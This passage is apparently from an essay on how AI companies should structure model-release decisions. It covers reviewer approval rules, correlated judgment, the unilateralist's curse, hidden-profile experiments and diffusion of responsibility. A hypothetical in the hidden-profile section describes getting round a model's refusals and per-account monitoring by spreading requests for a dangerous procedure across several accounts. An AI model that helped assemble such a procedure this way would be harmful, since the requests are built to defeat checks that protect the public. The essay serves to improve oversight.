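Two-key approval holds 81 more safe models than a single reviewer does and releases 16 fewer unsafe ones. It is the better rule if a false release is more than about five times (81/16) as bad as a false hold. Compared with a majority of three, two-key approval holds about 146 more safe models and stops about six more unsafe ones, so it is better only if a false release is at least about 23 times as bad as a false hold.

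Sah and Stiglitz offer a quicker way to derive the five-to-one ratio. The two-reviewer rules differ only when the reviewers disagree. In the example, they disagree on 194 of the 1,000 models, of which 162 are safe and 32 are unsafe. Most disputed models are therefore safe, even though a competent reviewer objected to each one. A company that holds them all makes about five false holds for every false release it prevents, which may still be worthwhile.

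Which approval rule is best depends on the stakes. Suppose a false hold costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected cost of a false release is then $20 billion, or 20 times that of a false hold. At that ratio, two-key approval, where two reviewers must both agree, has a much lower expected cost than one reviewer but a slightly higher one than a majority of three. If the damage were $300 billion, two-key approval would be better than the majority too, but requiring all three reviewers to agree would be better still. With these numbers, two-key approval is never the best rule for a company that has three independent reviewers, and its main advantage is that it needs only two.

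The break-even points also depend on how many candidates are unsafe. If only one in a hundred were, a false release would have to do about 56 times as much harm as a false hold before requiring a second approval was worthwhile. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, proved more generally that the worse the mix of projects, the more members of a committee should have to approve. A company whose models are becoming more dangerous therefore has a reason to require more approvals. Sah and Stiglitz also found that, if reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as the reviewers get better, so spending on better tests can reduce the need for vetoes.

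No company knows what proportion of its models are unsafe, so it can't determine the right rule from such a calculation alone. But it can state the figures it assumes. If it plans to test a held model again, it should also count a false hold as a delay, which is a much smaller loss than never releasing the model.

Reviewers may also change their standards when they know that someone else will check. In the 1985 model, reviewers who choose their own standards are more lenient in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. Suppose Heron's two key-holders each relax, and now approve 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. Together they hold about 10% of safe models and release 16% of unsafe ones, which is only slightly better than one strict reviewer. The second key has cut false releases from 20% to 16%, rather than to the 4% the company might have expected. Relaxing need not be careless, since in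 Sah and Stiglitz's model the lower standard maximises the organisation's profit.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The best-known argument for large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If a question has one right answer, and each judge independently has the same chance, above 50%, of finding it, then the chance that a majority is right rises with the number of judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five judges is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time reach the right answer by majority only 32% of the time.

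The benefit of requiring several approvals depends heavily on reviewers judging independently, which people who work together rarely do. Suppose that all of Heron's reviewers share a single judgment on half of the files and judge independently on the rest. The two-key false release rate is then 12%, the average of 20% for shared judgments and 4% for independent ones. Adding more keys hardly helps, and even with ten the rate is about 10%, because all ten reviewers still share one judgment on half of the files.

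A secret ballot would not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because the same things influence them all. At an AI company the most obvious common influence is the data, since both approvers see test results that leave out whatever the testers missed. They also have the same employer, which probably hired them for similar training and taught them similar ideas about which dangers are realistic. If both own shares in the company, the mistakes they have in common are more likely to be false releases than false holds. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared theories about the economy and looked at the same apparently healthy bank balance sheets.

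*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how shared evidence limits a group's accuracy. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror sees the same misleading hair. Adding jurors reduces mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't correct faults in the evidence itself, so a majority's accuracy can at best approach the probability that the evidence points to the right verdict. If Heron's test results would mislead even an ideal reader one time in ten, no panel that relies on them can expect to be right more than 90% of the time.

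Shared judgment limits what groups can do, but it doesn't make one person better than several. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for common influences, and under their assumptions large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Two key-holders who share a judgment half the time have a false release rate of 12% and a false hold rate of 14.5%. Adding a third who shares it too cuts false releases to 10.4% but raises false holds to almost 19%. Giving the original two enough separate evidence that they share a judgment only a fifth of the time cuts false releases to 7.2%, with about 17% false holds. In this example, a company would gain more from a second team of testers than from a third signature.

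Correlation can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. If two such reviewers approve a model, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to 1.5%. If ten approve it, the chance is slightly higher, at 1.7%, because complete agreement among ten people suggests that they shared one judgment. A single objection would show that they had judged separately, and the other nine approvals would then be overwhelming evidence of safety. This result depends on the example's assumption that reviewers either all share one judgment or all judge separately, but *When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about panels that someone may have captured. A captured panel and an honest one look most alike when they are unanimous, so it may be best to trust a verdict more when somebody dissents. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rule was to acquit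 a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

### Approvers who think about each other's votes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, considered jurors who think about when their votes will matter. If a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that, in that case, the eleven others found the evidence convincing and she is probably mistaken, so she votes to convict. If the others reason the same way, the jury can convict someone whom several members privately thought innocent.

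The same reasoning applies to approvers who must all agree to a release. When one of Heron's reviewers has doubts about a model and knows nothing else, the chance that it is unsafe is 47%. If four other people must also approve it, her vote matters only when all four say yes. If they are voting honestly, their approvals bring the chance down to about 0.2%, so she might sensibly ignore her own doubts.

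But if the other reviewers reason as she does, she cannot rely on them to vote honestly. Each approval is then weaker evidence that the model is safe, and the reviewers end up approving some, but not all, of the models they doubt. If a false release is ten times as bad as a false hold, the false release rate rises from 2.9% with three approvers to 6.8% with twelve, even though each added approver has a veto meant to prevent false releases. The twelve approvers also hold 26% of safe models, and with this weighting they do slightly worse overall than one reviewer deciding alone.

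Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in their general model, where unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury can convict more innocent people. Real people seem to follow the theory only partly. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested it in a laboratory with groups of three and six. As predicted, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the prediction, unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority rule did.

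The theory also assumes that jurors vote without talking and that a failed vote to convict is an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) relaxes these assumptions separately, by allowing either mistrials or some limited communication. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then have no reason to vote against their own judgment, and unanimity does better than any other rule. Heron's approvers are closer to this case, since they can meet, and a refusal usually leads to more testing. The risk that approvers will vote against their own judgment is greatest where they sign separately and each sees a list of colleagues who have already agreed or are expected to. However, discussing the file beforehand may lead approvers to make the same mistake.

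Another solution is to let people express doubt without blocking the release. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) compared the usual unanimity rules with majority voting in which any member may also cast a veto. They argue that the second arrangement is better for everyone involved. A reviewer with mild doubts can vote no to show the others her doubts, and keep the veto for a danger she is sure about. A release committee using this rule would ask each member both whether she favours release and whether she forbids it.

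### Several companies, each free to release

Everything above concerns one company, but a dangerous ability may reach the public through any of several companies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which each member of a group can act alone and the consequences fall on everyone. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not, but the release required only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

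If each of n parties has a probability p of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and they judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose five companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each relies on one reviewer who approves unsafe models 20% of the time. The chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The most optimistic company determines whether the public is exposed to the danger, even if all five care only about the public good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

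If Heron's company adopts two-key approval and the other four do not, its own false release rate falls from 20% to 4%, but the chance that at least one company releases such a model falls only from 67% to 61%. If all five adopt it, that chance is still 18%, more than four times the rate for one company. These combined chances would be lower if the companies tended to make the same mistakes, because their false releases would more often involve the same models. Either way, adding approvers at one company reduces only that company's contribution to the risk.

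Vetoes produce the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic person decides when anyone can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues show that the mathematics is the same with the sign changed. With five independent veto-holders, Heron's company would wrongly hold 41% of its safe models. An industry could therefore have both too many holds inside its careful companies and too many releases overall.

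One remedy is for each party to be more cautious the more parties there are. In one version of the paper's model, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With four parties, each should wait until its estimate is above zero by one standard deviation of the estimation error. A company could apply this by asking, before a release, why its rivals with similar models have held theirs back. It would need to know roughly how many rivals there are, and to care about more than beating them.

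The five companies could also agree to be bound by a majority vote. The chance of releasing the dangerous ability would then fall from 67% to about 6%, and they would wrongly withhold a safe one less than 1% of the time. But a company might take part in the vote and then ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether only those able to act should have a vote, when millions of other people may be affected. A law can prevent companies from ignoring the result by binding every company in a country, but if other countries have different laws, the most permissive government determines whether the ability is released, as the most optimistic company did before.

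*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticises their proposal, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made the occasional rebel useful in the past. The point about conformity is a weaker defence of unilateral action for AI companies, because their investors and customers urge them to release.

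## Whether groups judge better than individuals

The calculations so far leave out discussion, in which reviewers can share what they know and change each other's minds. Experiments suggest that groups usually judge better than their average member when everyone has the same information, but often miss the best choice when each member knows something the others don't.

### Committees that set interest rates

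Most central banks let a committee set interest rates, a technical judgment made repeatedly under uncertainty. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, left its rate-setting committee thinking that such groups were slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* with two experiments on Princeton students, each using 20 groups of five. The students made decisions alone and then together, so the researchers could compare each group with its own members.

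In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began half red and half blue. At a random point the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and students had to say which. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost one point for each extra draw after the change. Individuals chose the wrong colour 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when Blinder and Morgan left out the early rounds, in which students were still learning the game.

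The second experiment gave players a simulated economy to run for 20 quarters. At some point government spending rose or fell without warning, and players had to notice the effects and move the interest rate in the right direction. Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average, and individuals scored 85.3. Groups made their first move in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

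In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups did not wait for more data than individuals before changing the interest rate. Both acted a little over two quarters after the shock, on average. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, but they were sure that groups spent more actual time deciding. A release committee might therefore need no more test results than a chief executive, but it would still need time to meet.

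In the second experiment, groups scored 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity. The voting rule made almost no difference because once three or four students agreed, the others usually went along immediately. Requiring unanimity gives Heron's committee extra protection only if a member with doubts is willing to keep objecting.

The groups also did much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent judges. If five people judge independently and each is wrong 15.7% of the time, a majority of them is wrong 3% of the time. The student groups, whose members had all seen the same evidence, were wrong about 10% of the time.

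Economists at the Bank of England, where a committee took over interest rates from a government minister in 1997, ran a similar experiment. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, recruited 170 students at the London School of Economics and formed 34 committees of five. Members voted at separate computers, and the median vote became the committee's decision. Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. This gap overstates the committees' advantage, because the individual average includes the first rounds, when the students were still learning. But even in the last four rounds, students playing alone averaged only 51.

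Committees did better partly because one or two terrible players have little effect on a median vote. They also beat their median member by about 13 points, which Lombardelli and colleagues attribute largely to members pooling their judgment and learning from each other's votes. Judged by the final rounds, a committee did no better than its best member. A company could let its best judge decide alone, but only if it knew in advance who that was.

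Discussion didn't improve the committees' scores. Committees that could discuss their decisions scored 67, and those whose members could only see each other's votes scored 69, a difference that may be due to chance. Earlier trials with the Bank's own staff had produced a different result, and Lombardelli and colleagues expect discussion to matter more for real policy, which is far more complicated than the game.

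Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley, and groups again scored higher than individuals, 86.6 to 81.1. Weaker players gained the most from joining a group. After Blinder and Morgan adjusted for differences in ability, groups of eight scored only about one point more than groups of four, so most of the benefit came from the first few people. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which deciding together helped pairs with similar ability but hurt pairs with unequal ability.

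### A warning split between three reviewers

Everyone in the interest-rate games saw the same data. On a release committee, however, the biologist may be the only person who has read the laboratory studies closely, and the security engineer may be the only one who knows how the monitoring works. Suppose three of Heron's reviewers each know one thing the others do not.

| Reviewer | What only she knows |
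|---|---|
| Head of biosecurity | Heron refuses to give a certain dangerous procedure, but will explain each step to someone who asks about it separately |
| Head of security | The monitoring software checks each account by itself and cannot connect requests from different accounts |
| Head of customer accounts | An approved laboratory can open as many accounts as it likes |

All three reviewers also know that Heron passed its refusal tests and that outside red-teamers failed to extract the procedure in a single conversation. Each reviewer sees one small flaw in otherwise reassuring evidence and favours release. Together, the three facts mean that someone at an approved laboratory could spread the steps over several accounts and collect the whole procedure without setting off an alarm. If nobody connects these facts, nobody objects, and the company releases Heron whether it requires a majority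 vote, two-key approval or unanimity.

Facts that everyone knows are the most likely to come up. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. The committee then has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of hearing about the refusal tests, but only a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of hearing all three parts of the warning.

This reasoning follows Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They proposed that groups discuss only a sample of what their members know, and that facts known to many members are more likely to come up. They also expected people to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which for Heron's reviewers is release.

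Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four, while all three had the same number of bad points. Of the 18 groups in which every student read everything, 83% chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read about a different two of A's good points. Together, the four students still had all eight points, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because a group can identify the best option only if its members combine what they know.

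Before the discussion, about 23% of the students in those 38 groups preferred A. Seven of the groups (18%) chose it, so a group's choice was no better than that of one member picked at random. All seven had at least two members who favoured A from the start, so there is little sign that discussion uncovered the case for A in groups without that support.

Experienced people do no better. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 managing and supervisory board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they had to choose a manager from three candidates. Eight other board members who saw all the facts had each picked the best candidate. When the facts were divided among the members of a group, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. In 35 groups, at least two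 members had preferred the same candidate beforehand, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The board members were fairly confident that they had chosen well, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they had.

Many other experimenters have found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose information was split among their members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full facts, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups still chose the worse option even though their members wanted the same things and stood to earn money for choosing well.

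Spending longer on facts that everyone already knows does not improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. Groups spent more of their time on information that all members shared, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Heron's committee could likewise discuss the refusal tests all afternoon and be no closer to learning of the warning.

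### When discussion strengthens a leaning

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. If most of Heron's reviewers mildly favour release beforehand, they may strongly favour it afterwards. Psychologists call this group polarization. Lombardelli and colleagues trace the idea to experiments by Stoner in 1961 and Myers in 1982, and give two explanations. Members think of more arguments for the side most of them already support, and they move further in the direction the group approves of because they want to compare well with their peers. Stoner called the effect he saw a "risky shift", but a group that starts cautious can become more cautious in the same way.

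In Stasser and Titus's study, discussion also strengthened the majority's view, whether it was right or wrong. Among students who had all the facts, support for the best candidate rose from 67% before discussion to 85% after it. In one set of groups whose members each had only some of the facts, support for an inferior candidate rose from 61% to 75%. Repetition may be part of the reason. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that members hear the shared arguments several times and fail to allow for that.

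A committee made up mostly of people eager to launch will probably be even more eager after it meets. A company can therefore influence a decision through its choice of reviewers, even if it never tells them what to conclude.

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink, a more dramatic version of the same worry, in 1972 after studying American foreign-policy failures. He thought members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives, especially when the leader is forceful and time is short. The group may even adopt a plan that most of its members privately doubt. People have since used the theory to explain many other failures, including the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

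Experimental support for groupthink is much weaker than its fame suggests. Janis started from decisions that had turned out badly, so he could not tell how often equally close-knit groups decide well. Later reviewers found that laboratory groups seldom showed the whole pattern, and that closeness, which Janis considered the main cause, had no consistent effect. There is somewhat better evidence for domineering leadership as a cause.

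Groups may sometimes judge better when their members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues. Coffeng and colleagues mention other research linking familiarity to less sharing of information. This mixed evidence gives a company little reason to break up a release committee just because its members get on well.

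### Ways to improve a group's judgment

If reviewers write down their views before they talk, the first speaker is less likely to set the direction of the discussion. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, reports that people who try to recall the relevant facts beforehand are more likely to mention the ones only they know.

But writing in private isn't enough. Before meeting, Stasser and Titus's students recorded their preferences and the facts they remembered, and Coffeng's board members also recorded their preferences. Nobody shared these notes, and most groups still failed. A release committee would do better to circulate its members' notes and to ask for facts and doubts as well as a verdict. If each of Heron's three reviewers had a 90% chance of including her own fact in her note, the whole warning would reach the committee 73% of the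 time instead of 12.5%.

**Assigning roles.** A chair can tell everyone which reviewer is responsible for which part of the file. Colleagues then know to ask the head of security about the monitoring software, and the head of security knows that nobody else will raise its weaknesses. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiments here tested a different kind of role, in which members argue for or against an option.

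The results for that kind of role are disappointing. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups with an advocate for each option discussed more information, but Coffeng and colleagues report that these groups made no better decisions. Coffeng's team gave some boards either advocates or a table for listing pros and cons. Three of these 21 boards chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 boards that had neither. The difference could be due to chance, but the boards with advocates or a table felt they had weighed the pros and cons more carefully. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues consider that sample too small to settle the matter.

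**Asking for an answer instead of an opinion.** In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups had to name the guilty suspect in a crime, with the critical clues divided among the members. Of the groups that believed the evidence was enough to solve the case, 67% named the right suspect, compared with 35% of those that believed it was insufficient and that they could only make a judgment. This is the largest improvement among these results, but it isn't dependable. When Coffeng's team told the board members that one of the candidates was objectively the best, four-fifths of the groups still chose another.

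A release committee cannot be sure that its file contains the answer, since the tests may have missed something. Its chair could still ask members to solve a problem, such as how to get Heron to produce the dangerous procedure, instead of asking whether they feel comfortable with a launch.

While testing their experiment, Lombardelli and colleagues noticed that a committee sharing one computer tended to follow whoever was entering the votes, so they had members vote at separate machines. If a student gains influence by controlling the keyboard, a chief executive who opens the meeting by praising Heron will probably have more. This is a reason to let the leader speak last, but it doesn't show how much that improves decisions.

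Central banks differ widely in how much power the head of the committee has. Blinder and Morgan describe Alan Greenspan as coming close to dictating the Federal Reserve committee's decisions, while Mervyn King, as governor of the Bank of England, let his committee outvote him. In Blinder and Morgan's Berkeley experiment, half of the groups were led by the member who had scored highest alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double the reward. These groups did no better than those without a leader.

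**Averaging separate estimates.** Suppose the true chance that Heron causes a disaster is 3%, and three reviewers estimate it at 1%, 2% and 9%. These estimates are off by 2, 1 and 6 percentage points, or 3 points on average. The average of the estimates is 4%, which is off by 1 point, because the errors partly cancel. The error of the average is never larger than the average error of the separate estimates, though it can be larger than the error of the best one. The Bank's experiment, in which silent committees used the median instead of the average, is evidence that a mechanical rule can work as well as a conversation.

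Averaging reviewers' judgments cannot reveal a risk that becomes clear only when their separate facts are combined. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person therefore votes guilty, and any way of combining the votes gives a guilty verdict. If they had pooled their evidence, they would have had three facts for innocence and two for guilt. Heron's reviewers should therefore share their facts before estimating the risk separately.

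Making the committee bigger is a poor substitute for these steps. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden-profile task to online groups of between 4 and 32 people. Members of medium-sized groups did best, even though larger groups tended to share more facts.

### From the laboratory to a release committee

Inexperience probably doesn't explain why the students failed at hidden profiles, since the Dutch board members failed about as often. But a release committee works under very different conditions, some of which should help it. Stasser and Titus, like Coffeng's team, took back the candidates' descriptions before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory. The board members also had only fifteen minutes to decide, while Heron's reviewers can reread the file for weeks and order another test. Experimenters also divide the facts so that most members start out preferring the wrong option. Nobody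 knows how often the facts in a real release file are divided that way, so the 18% success rate can't be used to predict how often committees at AI companies would succeed.

Other differences make the laboratory results look too optimistic. The students played the interest-rate game dozens of times and saw their score after every round. A release committee decides far less often, and if it wrongly holds a model, it may never find out. The students earned money for being right, whereas executives with shares may earn money for launching. In the hidden-profile experiments, people kept useful facts to themselves even when they had no reason to hide them, but an employee whose information would delay a launch does have a reason to stay quiet.

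None of these experiments compares a committee with a well-advised chief executive. The individuals in the interest-rate games had no advisers, and the Berkeley leaders had little authority beyond breaking ties. The gain in accuracy is therefore a reason to consult several people, but not necessarily to give them a vote. Heron's chief executive could collect three separate written assessments, ask each assessor what they know that the others might not, and average their estimates of the risk. She might then judge Heron about as accurately as a committee would, if she is willing to act on an answer she doesn't like.

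## Whether sharing a decision weakens responsibility

A committee able to judge a file well can still fail to do so because each member leaves the hard work to the others. Hamilton objected that sharing power hides fault from outsiders. Psychologists have studied a related effect inside the group, called diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible when others share the duty to act.

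### Bystanders in an emergency

Darley and Latané (1968) made the idea famous with an experiment described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They were responding to reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes the intercom cut him off. The students could not tell how anyone else was reacting.

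| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the cut-off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do.

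The groups were small, and the victim may still get help even if each listener is slower to respond. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure before the cut-off, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, almost the same as for a single listener. But the single listeners were faster. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought four others were listening. A release committee can be slow, provided that somebody speaks up before the launch.

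Later research has made the effect look less general. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies from the 1960s to 2010. People were usually less likely to help when others were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those more quickly. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone, and 6% if someone else was with them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

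Footage of real emergencies also gives a more favourable picture of bystanders than laboratory experiments do. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of that by about 10%. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. The definition of intervening was broad enough to include calming gestures, and PsyPost notes that some of the bystanders may have been drinking. The footage shows that someone in a crowd can help even when many others do nothing, but it doesn't refute Darley and Latané, because it can't show whether each person would have been more likely to act if alone.

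The danger in a release file is much less obvious than the danger in a street fight. Heron's reviewers would read about it in a hedged sentence in a long report, and might wonder whether it was a danger at all. Their uncertainty would be closer to the conditions in which bystanders hesitate. In the seizure experiment, 26 of 65 students said afterwards that they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

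### When one vote rarely matters

Unlike bystanders, committee members have a job to do, usually have to vote, and may have their votes recorded. A committee member who votes against a dangerous release may also be outvoted, whereas a bystander who goes for help knows that the victim will get it. Experiments on joint decisions are closer to a committee member's situation.

Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice, which were healthy, were surplus laboratory animals that would normally have been gassed. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without seeing each other's choices. Each member who chose the money received it, but if even one member chose it, all eight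 mice died.

Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% chose the money. Of those in groups, 58.6% did, even though a member whose choice decided the outcome would kill eight mice instead of one. All the mice in the group condition died.

Most of those deaths resulted from the voting rule. If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, the chance that all eight would refuse the money would have been 0.54^8, or less than 1%, so nearly all the mice would have died anyway. If the rule had instead required all eight to choose the money before any mouse died, and 58.6% of members had chosen it independently, about 1% of groups would have killed their mice. Falk and Szech did not test that rule, and people might have behaved differently under it. But requiring a committee to agree unanimously before releasing an AI model is much more like that rule than the one they tested.

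Falk and Szech explain the change in behaviour by the chance of being pivotal, meaning that one's own choice decides the outcome. In their model, a person takes the money if u > p × c, where u is what the money is worth to her, c is how much she minds causing the harm, and p is her estimate of the chance that she is pivotal. When p is small, she may take the money even if she minds the harm a lot, because she expects the mice to die whatever she does. The participants' answers fit this model. Of the 17 group members who expected all the others to save the mice, only one took the money. People may adjust such beliefs to excuse what they have done, so in a second experiment Falk and Szech also asked 87 outsiders to predict the choices. The outsiders' predictions were similar to the participants' own.

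The second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a children's cancer charity. Of people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3% kept the money. When members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, the figure was 72.1%, largely because hardly anyone gave up the money once someone else had destroyed the donation. When people repeated the experiment, selfish choices rose by more than 12 percentage points in both kinds of group but barely changed among people deciding alone. Executives who find that their objections never change anything may similarly conclude that objecting is pointless. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) published the study with the same main findings.

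The model applies to Heron with one change. For a reviewer who thinks Heron is unsafe, u is what she gains by approving it anyway, such as her colleagues' goodwill or a bonus that depends on the launch. How often her refusal would change the result depends on the approval rule. The table assumes each of the other reviewers would independently approve Heron 90% of the time.

| Rule | Her refusal changes the result if | Chance |
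|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | Always | 100% |
| Two-key approval | The other key-holder approves | 90% |
| Unanimity of five | All four others approve | 66% |
| Majority of three | The other two disagree | 18% |
| Majority of five | The other four split evenly | 5% |
| Any one of five can release | All four others refuse | 0.01% |

If causing an unsafe release would weigh on her ten times as much as approving is worth to her, she refuses whenever her chance of being pivotal is above 10%, so she would object under the first four rules and go along with the launch under the last two. Majority voting in a large committee weakens responsibility in this sense, while a veto mostly preserves it. The last row also applies to five rival companies with similar models. An executive at any of them can tell herself, often correctly, that someone else would release the dangerous ability anyway.

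The table leaves out some things that would make her more willing to object. She might persuade the others, or want her dissent on record. Some people also refuse to do what they think is wrong even when refusing achieves nothing. In the mouse experiment, about 18% of group members who thought their choice could not change the outcome still gave up the money.

A veto helps less with the work that comes before the vote. Suppose a long appendix describes Heron's weakness, and each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it if she reads carefully. If the other four all read carefully, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5^4, or 6%, so the fifth reviewer's effort rarely changes anything and she may decide to skim. If all five reason like this, nobody reads the appendix properly, and reviewers can't use a veto over a weakness they haven't noticed. This is another reason for a chair to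 make one named reviewer responsible for each part of the file.

People may also want to share a decision because it protects them. They report feeling less responsibility and regret after a majority vote than after deciding alone. In groups without clear roles, members tend to claim credit for successes and avoid blame for failures. Outsiders may also find it harder to punish group members, especially if they cannot tell who did what. Most of this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that executives have a reason to prefer a committee even if the committee judges no better than they would.

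That protection can be useful too. People who must answer personally for a decision with grave risks, such as whether to allow a drug that might kill some patients, become more likely to delay it or pass it to someone else. A chief executive who alone would be blamed for Heron might hold back a safe model for the same reason.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Accountability doesn't always make people more careful, though naming one decision-maker is meant to have that effect. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it does nothing, and when it makes them worse. People tend to look for flaws in their own thinking if they learn, before they see the evidence, that they must justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants, they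 tend to drift towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

Heron's chief executive should therefore know, before she reads the file, that she will have to explain her decision to people whose preferences she doesn't know. Investors waiting for a launch date are a poor audience because she already knows they want the model released.

What a decision-maker has to explain also matters. Under process accountability she answers for how she reached the decision, and under outcome accountability for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. People who had to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities, and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action.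 Researchers think people become anxious and rigid when they have to answer for results they can't control.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organisations. The participants usually didn't know which procedures their judges would approve, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees generally do know, so they can follow the approved steps, keep the paperwork and blame bad luck for the result, even when the steps are poor.

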